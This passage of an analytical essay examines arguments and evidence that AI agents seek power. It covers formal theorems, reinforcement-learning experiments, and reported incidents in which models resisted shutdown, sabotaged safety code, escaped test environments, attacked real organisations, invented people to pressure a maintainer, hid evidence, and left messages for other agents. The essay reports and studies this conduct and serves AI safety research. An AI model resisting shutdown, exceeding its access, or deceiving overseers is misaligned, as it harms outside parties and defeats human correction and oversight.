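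Their theorem doesn't assume random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be distributed among the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in six, and one of the rooms has it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for environments where the larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost can end the game at once, while staying alive leaves thousands of endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

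The result about shutdown relies on several assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
2. The agent follows the best possible policy for its reward function.
3. It cares about its average reward in the long run, so it is extremely patient.
4. Shutdown is a single state that it can't leave, and it could stay in several other states instead.
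5. "Most" means most ways of distributing the rewards, and each way counts equally.

The fifth assumption matters most for real AI. Designers don't assign rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others. But they argue that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner and colleagues define power without reference to other people, so a robot alone in an empty building could have plenty of it. They conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

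Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which the move that leads to more power is usually not the best one. The theorem therefore doesn't simply follow from defining power as the ability to get what you want. In the example, one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, but the first move is best only a third of the time. Similarly, a large airport may have flights to three cities while a small one nearby has quicker flights to two of them. The large airport offers more options, but a traveller who is equally likely to want any of the three cities needs it only one time in three.

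### From ideal agents to trained ones

Real agents rarely find the best possible policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the argument still holds if an agent's way of making decisions is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another.

If Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and these are worth 10, 5 and 0, it will choose to die. If we swap the values of dying and the cherry, it will choose the cherry, and if we swap dying and the apple, it will choose the apple. Each setting of the values that leads to death has two counterparts that lead to survival. More generally, if every setting that leads to one kind of outcome has n separate counterparts that lead to another kind, the second kind is chosen under at least n times as many settings as the first.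 This also applies to some procedures that are far from optimal, including picking an outcome at random. It doesn't apply to a program that always makes the same move, because changing the values doesn't change what it does.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that agents with better learning methods are easier to redirect by changing their rewards. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult game in which the player explores a temple. An early learning program called DQN never found its way out of the first room, so rewarding it for treasure elsewhere could not make it leave. A program that explores well can learn to fetch whichever treasure earns the most reward. They infer that AI agents may have been harmless partly because they couldn't carry out complicated plans, so the danger could grow as the agents improve.

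This still leaves out what training does to an agent's goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. The agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin had a goal of this kind. The trained agent then meets a new situation, where it can shut down or move among other states. If it is patient enough and could keep returning to n of these states, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, the share is at least 75%, and with 99 it is at least 99%.

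Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, that all rewards are zero or more, that no situation from training can be reached from the new one, and that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. Together, the last two assumptions mean that training places no limits on what the agent wants in the new situation, so however often it accepted shutdown in training, it would be no more likely to accept it now.

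Real neural networks usually apply some of what they learn in one situation to similar ones. They may learn the wrong thing, as the coin-collecting agent did, but it would be surprising if a million examples made no difference. So the result shows that good behaviour in training doesn't logically guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but it isn't a realistic estimate of how often a trained system would resist shutdown.

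### When does power attract almost any agent?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney looks for a version of the argument that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He assumes that an agent maximises the expected value of the final outcome, and he represents our ignorance of its goals by giving it random ones. On his account, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes.

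If one situation offers every option that another does and at least one more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range of options in every direction, practically every agent will prefer it. Tarsney suggests that money and computing power come close to extending options this way, because they help with almost any project. The same reasoning applies to survival, since an agent that stays alive can usually still do nothing, and to free information, which the agent can always ignore.

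But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A shield lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A booster lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. This is what each device is worth to two different agents:

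| Agent | Shield | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes nearly every outcome wants protection from the one bad one, while an agent that likes hardly any wants help reaching the one good one. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what random agents will choose in all such cases.

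The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent has a chance to gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both agents in the table would value that power at nearly 1. Whether they would take risks to get it depends on how good their present prospects are, as it did for the helper that could try to seize its camera.

So Tarsney finds the argument most useful for predicting the behavior of agents powerful enough to have a good chance of controlling nearly everything. It is much less useful in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't come close to that much control, and where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up things like a quiet private life.

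He also points out that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each is happy to go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. A machine that wanted what people wanted could gain a lot of power without taking any from them.

### Thorstad's objections

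David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a claim strong enough to support the case for catastrophe. He separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

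Thorstad gives himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He is happy with a monthly salary and doesn't want to rule the world. Most people are like this, so the usefulness of power doesn't show that an intelligent agent would pursue it no matter what.

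A common reply is that AI systems will have the wrong goals, but Thorstad argues that a goal can be slightly wrong without being catastrophic. A system that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't kill anyone to promote tea drinking. The argument works only if systems care far too little about avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, or care so much about something else that it outweighs this concern. He doubts that training language models would produce such systems. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

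That answer is weak evidence about what a system would do, since Dung argued that a system can give good moral answers without having moral goals. But Thorstad is right that examples of mildly wrong goals don't establish that severely wrong ones are likely.

Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't establish the strongest claim, because an agent can avoid shutdown without trying to disempower anyone. Keeping options open might even be a reason to leave people alone. He cites Dmitri Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

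In one of his objections, he replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a group of connected states with no exit, where the robot does harmless things like counting sheep. Suppose the robot at the fork can go left into a Dreamland with 100 states, or right to the same three rooms as before. If all 103 rewards come from the same distribution, the highest one is in Dreamland about 97% of the time. The robot usually avoided shutdown before, but now it usually enters Dreamland, where it is as harmless as if it were shut down.

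One might reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting 40 sheep and counting 41, and would value all of Dreamland roughly as much as shutdown. Thorstad finds this plausible, but it also undermines the original argument. If the number of states doesn't matter in Dreamland, the three rooms shouldn't count for three times as much as shutdown just because there are three of them.

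He makes a similar point about people. If he met an old woman at the kerb, he could help her across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of these are crimes, so if we shuffled the values he places on them, a crime would usually have the highest value. This doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing and moral learning did not assign those values at random.

### Where the disagreement lies

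These objections seriously weaken arguments that count goals, but they don't affect the calculation about the coffee robot, which is about whether interfering would serve one particular goal. Thorstad's answer to Russell therefore has to be about the penalty c. Someone who could rob a bank safely but wouldn't has, in effect, a very large penalty for robbery. Because that penalty comes from his conscience, it also covers methods that no lawmaker thought of.

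Thorstad and Russell mainly disagree about whether machines will have something like a sense of what is wrong. Thorstad expects systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing to acquire a broad, if imperfect, one. Russell was talking about machines that optimise a fixed objective and give no weight to anything the designer forgot to include in it. Both could be right about different systems, depending on how engineers train them.

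Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that power is useful for many goals, and Tarsney says he hasn't shown that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He also accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power, but he thinks that if we know nothing about its preferences, it is just as likely to want power for its own sake. The possibility of aversion therefore gives no overall reason to expect restraint. Thorstad would say that we do know something about the preferences of these systems, because we know roughly how developers train them and what the developers are trying to achieve.

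Tarsney and Thorstad also apply different standards of proof. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad notes that governments and donors have already responded to the risk with new policies and hundreds of millions of dollars, and he wants an argument strong enough to justify that response. An argument that falls short of his standard could still give developers a good reason to check, before they release a powerful agent, what it does when someone tries to shut it down.

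## Experiments: when reward-trained agents seek power or attack rivals

Researchers could test whether an agent seeks control over others only as a means by making control useless to it and checking whether it still tries to get it. People file tax returns only as a means, for example, because they would stop if income tax were abolished. Few experiments make control useless to the agent. Most count how often an agent attacks, gathers resources or resists shutdown when doing so also helps it earn reward or finish a job. The most informative experiments vary how useful aggression is.

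### Apples and wolves

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two agents in a simple video game called Gathering. Each agent was a small neural network that learned by Q-learning and earned a reward of 1 for every apple it picked. Apples grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits put its rival out of the game for a while. Hitting the rival earned no reward.

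After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed a rival for longer.

Suppose ten apples grow every 100 steps and the agents get five each. An agent that removes its rival for 100 steps gets all ten, so the attack gains it five apples, minus any it misses while aiming. If 200 apples grow in that time but an agent can pick only 50, it will pick 50 whether or not the rival is there, so the attack gains it nothing.

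In the real experiment, even patient agents didn't learn to attack when apples were extremely plentiful. When there were fewer apples, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) attacked more, because an attack takes time now but brings extra apples later. The agents also had a defensive reason to attack, since an agent that never fired at an aggressive rival would spend much of the game out of play.

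This comes close to the tax-return test. When attacking didn't help them get more apples, the agents didn't learn to do it, so the attacks look like a means of getting apples. The agents also learned without reasoning about each other, each treating its rival as part of its surroundings. In this respect, their attacks were more like poisoning ants in a kitchen than trying to chair the residents' committee.

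Leibo and colleagues also compared agents with smaller and larger networks, and suggest that network size can stand for cognitive capacity. In Gathering, agents with the larger network attacked more, apparently because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased their prey. When one caught it, every wolf nearby got a reward, which was bigger if both were there. Here hunting together was the harder skill, but wolves with the larger network hunted alone less often.

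Greater capacity made agents more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in the other. This counts against the idea that intelligence itself makes an agent want power, although these networks were tiny and far from generally intelligent. The results fit the view that ability helps an agent do whatever the situation rewards.

### Pecking orders without a reward for rank

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied something closer to rank. Their agents played Chicken, a game named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In each round, an agent either gave way or pressed on, and received one of these rewards:

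| | Opponent gives way | Opponent presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives way | 0 | −2 |
| Agent presses on | 5 | −10 |

The researchers trained 300 separate groups of six agents with a standard policy gradient method. They paired the agents at random for each round, and each agent could observe only which opponent it was facing. The reward function didn't include rank, but the groups settled into stable pecking orders, in which one agent of each pair usually pressed on and the other gave way.

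We can see why from the rewards. If an opponent gives way with probability q, the average reward for pressing on is

5q − 10(1 − q)

and the average reward for giving way is

−2(1 − q)

If an opponent gives way with a probability q above 8/13, or about 62%, an agent does best by always pressing on against it. The opponent then does best by always giving way, because losing 2 is better than losing 10. An agent that dominates all the others earns 5 a round, and one that gives way to all the others loses 2.

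The top and bottom agents had the same learning method and reward function, so we don't need to suppose that the top agent wanted power more. Which agent rose seems to have been arbitrary, as the 300 groups produced 248 different pecking orders. Only 17 of these contained a loop, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A.

The more the researchers scrambled the information about who the opponent was, the weaker the pecking orders became. This suggests that the agents had learned which opponents would give way, rather than a general tendency to press on. Beginners could also pick up the pecking order from trained agents. When two trained agents joined four beginners, the beginners typically settled about 80% of the relationships among themselves the same way the original group had, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

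Rachum and colleagues found that their agents' hierarchies resembled those of male CD-1 mice, the strain that would press a lever for a fight. In both, the top and bottom ranks were the clearest. But the researchers chose the agents' learning rate to maximize this similarity, so it is weak evidence that mice and agents form hierarchies for the same reason.

The rules of the game also left the agents little alternative. Two agents that took turns pressing on would each average 1.5 a round, but these agents couldn't take turns because they knew only who their opponent was, not what had happened last time. The result should still worry designers, because it shows that agents can learn to behave dominantly without being rewarded for rank, as long as clashes are penalized and whoever presses on gets more.

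### Points and power in text games

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues built MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games in which players choose what a character does. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score as many points as it could. The agent behaved less morally and was less averse to power than one that picked its moves at random.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world. It measures power by adding up four kinds: physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and effects on social status. It then averages the total over several playthroughs.

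This definition is so broad that a miser who gains three units of money gets the same power score as a cult leader who gains three units of influence. A doctor who cures a village might also score highly for influencing well-being. The scores don't measure whether a character wanted power for its own sake.

The games' plots also make the results harder to interpret. If a game awards points for becoming king, an agent that schemes its way to the throne is doing what it was rewarded for. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about the effects of particular rewards than about reward learning in general. It shows that an agent can learn ruthless behaviour from stories in which ruthlessness scores well and carries no penalty. Pan and colleagues also found that fairly simple methods could make agents behave better, sometimes with little loss of points.

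### Do reward-trained language models pursue instrumental goals more often?

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues gave language models tasks and looked for signs that they were pursuing means such as survival or extra resources, even when these went against what people wanted. One model, given the task of making money, set about copying itself. Models trained mainly by direct reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, showed more of this behaviour than models trained on human ratings.

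Training on human ratings usually involves reinforcement learning too, so the comparison is between two kinds of reward. It therefore supports the inference from reward learning to conflict less than it seems to. The models also differed in ability, and a stronger model may find the option of copying itself when a weaker one wouldn't. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to compare copies of one model at different stages of training, as Højmark and colleagues did when they measured reward-seeking in o3.

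In an experiment published in late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to those tasks. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in about 12% of trials.

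The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same in both cases, so they can't fully explain the difference. Plausibly, the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat when it is forbidden tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, and by cheating against the rules it may have learned to act like such a person. If so, reinforcement learning could make a model seek power without rewarding power, by making it act more like someone who would want it. The experiments on openly available models described earlier found that cheating led to wider misbehaviour in only some tests.

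### Resistance to shutdown

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, which published its first results in 2025. A model worked through simple maths problems and learned partway through that its computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it hadn't been instructed to allow it, and in seven when it had.

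Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were unclear, because the model had been asked both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which came first. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. A model that wanted above all to survive would presumably have resisted anyway, unless it was hiding that goal.

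Palisade then tested clearer instructions on more models. Some still resisted in some runs, so ambiguous instructions don't explain every case. Resistance was more common when the instructions suggested the model would never run again.

That last result could come from a wish to survive, or the model could be imitating fiction. Language models were trained on many stories in which an AI learns that its makers plan to destroy it, and the AI usually resists. Mentioning a permanent end may prompt a model to continue the story. If a model resists only because it is imitating a character, it could still do damage, but we should expect its behaviour to vary a lot with the wording, as it did here.

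Either way, the simplest explanation for most of the resistance is that the model is trying to finish its task, as Russell said of the coffee robot. Reinforcement learning could strengthen this tendency, because training usually rewards finishing tasks and rarely rewards stopping halfway.

### Agents on the open internet

In 2026, several AI agents attacked real organisations while taking tests of hacking skill. OpenAI agents escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), they were trying to get the solutions to the test. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* reports that several agents had left each other messages for months without anyone noticing. Cooperation like this could make a future takeover easier,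 but stealing the answers to a test is also an obvious way to get a high score.

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three cases among about 141,000 test runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. In each case, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data called a flag. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the set-up.

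| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
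| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic hadn't yet investigated this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic wrote that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and that the incidents looked more like operational failures than alignment failures. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, but it withdrew part of its earlier explanation because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the flag.

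Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it found showed the year as 2026. Researchers showed the same evidence, without the rest of the run, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

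The researchers also restarted the run from various points with clearer signs that it was real. Mythos 5 more readily admitted that it might harm somebody, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run, but it continued its attack in most of the reruns.

### The British test

A separate incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

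Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs, and five other models took none in a combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change, and when somebody publicly challenged the code, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the change. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Anthropic had found no attempts to hide evidence and no coordination between agents in the four incidents from its own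 tests, so the British incident was worse in both respects.

These numbers give a better idea of how often such behaviour can occur than Anthropic's much larger search, which eventually covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as its four. Most of those runs probably gave the model neither a hard hacking task nor an open route to the internet, so a model that caused no serious incidents in them may still be dangerous when it has both.

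### Did the agents want power?

AISI concluded that the agents took these actions to complete the task. The Mythos 5 incident in Anthropic's tests fits this explanation. The model needed an account to publish its package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found an email service that didn't require one and continued the attack.

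This closely resembles Omohundro's chess robot and is perhaps the clearest real example of an agent seeking a resource purely as a means. Mythos 5 sought money when the next step required it and stopped when it found another way. An agent that valued money or power for its own sake would have had a reason to keep looking.

Some of the agents also tried to abandon their tasks, which we wouldn't expect if they enjoyed having access to other people's computers. A better test would be to give an agent the flag early on. If it then discarded the passwords it had stolen, that would be good evidence that it had wanted them only to find the flag. If it kept collecting passwords, we would need another explanation.

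In some of AISI's runs, however, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, which might explain why it tried others. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. They may have found the forbidden route first, or thought it easier. This shows that agents sometimes use forbidden means even when they have a legitimate way to finish the task, but it doesn't establish a drive to dominate.

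The coffee robot's penalty for interfering suggests how biased reasoning could have contributed. Suppose an agent values the flag at 1 and has a penalty of 10 for attacking real people. If an attack is certain to succeed and the agent believes there is a probability p that the targets are real, attacking is worth

1 − 10p

The agent will refuse to attack if it thinks the probability that there are people it would harm is above 10%, and will attack if it thinks the probability is lower. An agent that is keen to finish can therefore attack despite a strong objection to harming people, by persuading itself that they probably don't exist. Training an agent to care about people won't be enough if it can reason this way.

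Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its reinforcement learning runs, but the rate didn't rise during training, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging it. When the company added more reinforcement learning tasks meant to teach good conduct, biased reasoning became less common on a separate test. The investigation found no single cause. It doesn't support the claim that reward learning always makes such behaviour worse, but it doesn't rule out that reward learning contributed.

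### Role-play and models that recognise tests

A hacking exercise requires a model to play an attacker, so a model that attacks is partly doing its job. If it thinks the target is simulated, it isn't trying to do real harm. This makes the incidents weaker evidence about how the models would behave in, say, an accounts department. But the excuse is less convincing once a model has seen evidence that the target is real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

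Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test later models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models always first stated, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these rates imply for the real world.

A model that detects a test can behave better or worse than it would in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of trials and detects that half of them are tests. If it never misbehaves when it detects a test, it must misbehave in 20% of the other trials, and it may misbehave that often in real use. If it misbehaves only when it detects a test, because nobody can get hurt, it may never misbehave in real use.

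XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise when they are being tested. The tests so far can't settle this, since a model that had learned to behave well and one that had learned to spot tests could produce the same results.

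### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have to judge the risk from their models despite these difficulties. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. It argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that a severe problem affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

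METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

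Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents from Anthropic's tests, with access to the transcripts and the company's employees.

A low risk that depends mainly on limited ability may not last, as Turner and Tadepalli also warned.

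## Proposals to build in care, obedience or no goals at all

If the risk from today's models is low mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, people will need another reason to trust more capable ones. Geoffrey Hinton wants to give advanced AI something like a mother's concern for her baby. Yann LeCun wants machines that can pursue only the goals people set, within built-in limits. Yoshua Bengio wants systems that make predictions but have no goals of their own.

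### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton made his proposal in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes his prediction that smart AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to "get more control". He doesn't expect people to win a struggle for control against something much cleverer than they are, so he wants the AI to care what happens to them. Otherwise, he says, it will replace them. His precedent is "a mother being controlled by her baby", which he calls the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

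He has repeated the idea many times since. Zhao (2025), who interviewed him that December, reports that he had held the view for only a few months. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, mentions a Canadian radio segment from February 2026 and says he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because, in his words, "you can't fire your mother". According to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026), he urged the same thing around the time of a summit in New York, and cognitive scientists disputed it. In October, Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026) reported his view that humanity is finished once a superintelligent AI's concern for itself outweighs its protection of people.

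Hinton recommends giving AI an instinct to care but admits, according to Entrepreneur, that he doesn't know how to build it. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

A caring AI would still have a use for control. A mother locks the medicine cupboard and would fight a stranger who tried to take her baby. Hinton's proposal therefore changes the AI's final goal but leaves the instrumental reasons for seeking power in place.

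### Does the baby control its mother?

A baby influences its mother a great deal, but it gets its way only when she agrees that this would be good for it. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning by crying, but she decides whether it needs milk, a clean nappy or a doctor. If it is crying because she took away the scissors, she doesn't give them back.

Adults cared for by an AI mother would be in much the same position. A woman who wanted to climb a dangerous mountain might be unable to buy a plane ticket, and her complaints might have as much effect as the baby's crying for the scissors. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes Hinton as saying "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies". Babies grow up, and good parents prepare them to manage alone, but we might never become able to manage without the AI.

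LeCun, quoted by Harrison Dupré in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, says that most people have no trouble leading groups of people smarter than themselves, and that political, business and military leaders often have smarter staff. This is a good counterexample to Hinton's claim that the mother is the only model of a more intelligent being directed by a less intelligent one. But a general's smarter adviser needs a salary, can lose the job, and couldn't defeat the army alone. A superintelligence might have no such reasons to take orders.

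### What the care would have to be about

According to Zhao, Hinton explained that evolution put enormous effort into maternal instincts, and that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying. Suppose engineers copied this literally and gave a robot nurse a punishment of 1 for every minute it heard crying. The nurse could end the punishment by feeding the baby, sedating it or switching off its own microphone. The robot would need to want more than silence, as human parents usually do.

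Steven Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that sympathy alone might lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He thinks it would also need something like people's wish for approval, which he credits with stopping them from drugging their unhappy friends. He would leave out the rewards that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

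An AI would also have to care about the right beings. Byrnes thinks people have inborn ways of recognising other people, from cues such as faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These reliably make us care about our families and not about bacteria, but people disagree about flies. A machine could care about too many things or too few. Suppose a city of 100,000 people shares a power station with a computer that runs a million video game characters. In a power shortage, an AI that counted every character as a person would cut the city's power first, and an AI that didn't count the people at all wouldn't mind doing so.

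### Would the care last?

Hinton thinks it would because most AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", since they won't want us to die. The father who refuses a pill that would make him stop caring about his daughter reasons the same way. This reasoning is sound, but an AI with a mistaken goal, such as only keeping people calm, would have the same reason to stop anyone from correcting it. Engineers would therefore need to get the care right before the AI became too powerful to change.

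Hinton said "most", and the exceptions could matter. If there were 100 such systems, each with an independent 99% chance of keeping its concern for people, the chance that they all kept it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The caring systems would have a reason to restrain the others, but people would then depend on the caring ones to win.

An AI also has to care about people more than it cares about what it would give up for them. Suppose it values a project at 100 if the project uses all of a region's land and electricity, and it values the welfare of the people there at 5. If the people need 1% of these resources, leaving them that share lowers the project's value by 1, so the AI leaves it. If they need 10%, the loss would be 10, so the AI takes the resources. It cares about the people in both cases, much as a farmer may be fond of a pig and still send it to slaughter. Hinton's remark about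 an AI whose concern for itself outweighs its protection of people suggests that he sees this problem.

Feelings aren't the only reason human parents care for their children. Harrison Dupré notes in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that Hinton himself mentioned the social pressure on mothers to look after their children. A superintelligence might not need to fear anyone's disapproval.

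Byrnes went back and forth on this problem for a long time, and he presents it as a conversation between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could plan lies that nobody had a realistic chance of catching, so it might never imagine being caught. The optimist replies that people also act out of pride, and can care how they would look to a cartoon character even though it could never catch them.

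The pessimist then says that people go badly wrong when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who held a lot of power for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, especially since, as the optimist admits, his power wasn't absolute. The optimist's better suggestion is that if human kindness does need occasional reminders from other people, engineers might find out why and build an AI that doesn't need them, though nobody has done this yet.

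### Can a machine care at all?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal feelings in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Boran agrees and adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which would guarantee nothing once the machine's incentives changed. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes a reply that agrees with Thagard but argues that the problem goes beyond biochemistry, because simulated emotion is strategic.

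People's safety depends on what a machine dependably does, even if Thagard is right that a computer can't feel what a mother feels. A machine without hormones could still care about people in the sense of having their welfare as a final goal. It would do so if it protected them even when this set back its other goals and nobody was watching, and found new ways to protect them when the old ones failed.

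The objection that a machine's concern might be strategic is harder to answer. A machine could show concern for people because doing so serves some other goal, like Bostrom's agent that cooperates for years because people keep its computers running. Its warm words would sound the same whether it cared or not. This is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's expressions of love, but it doesn't rule out a machine that has people's welfare as a final goal.

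### The trouble with "maternal"

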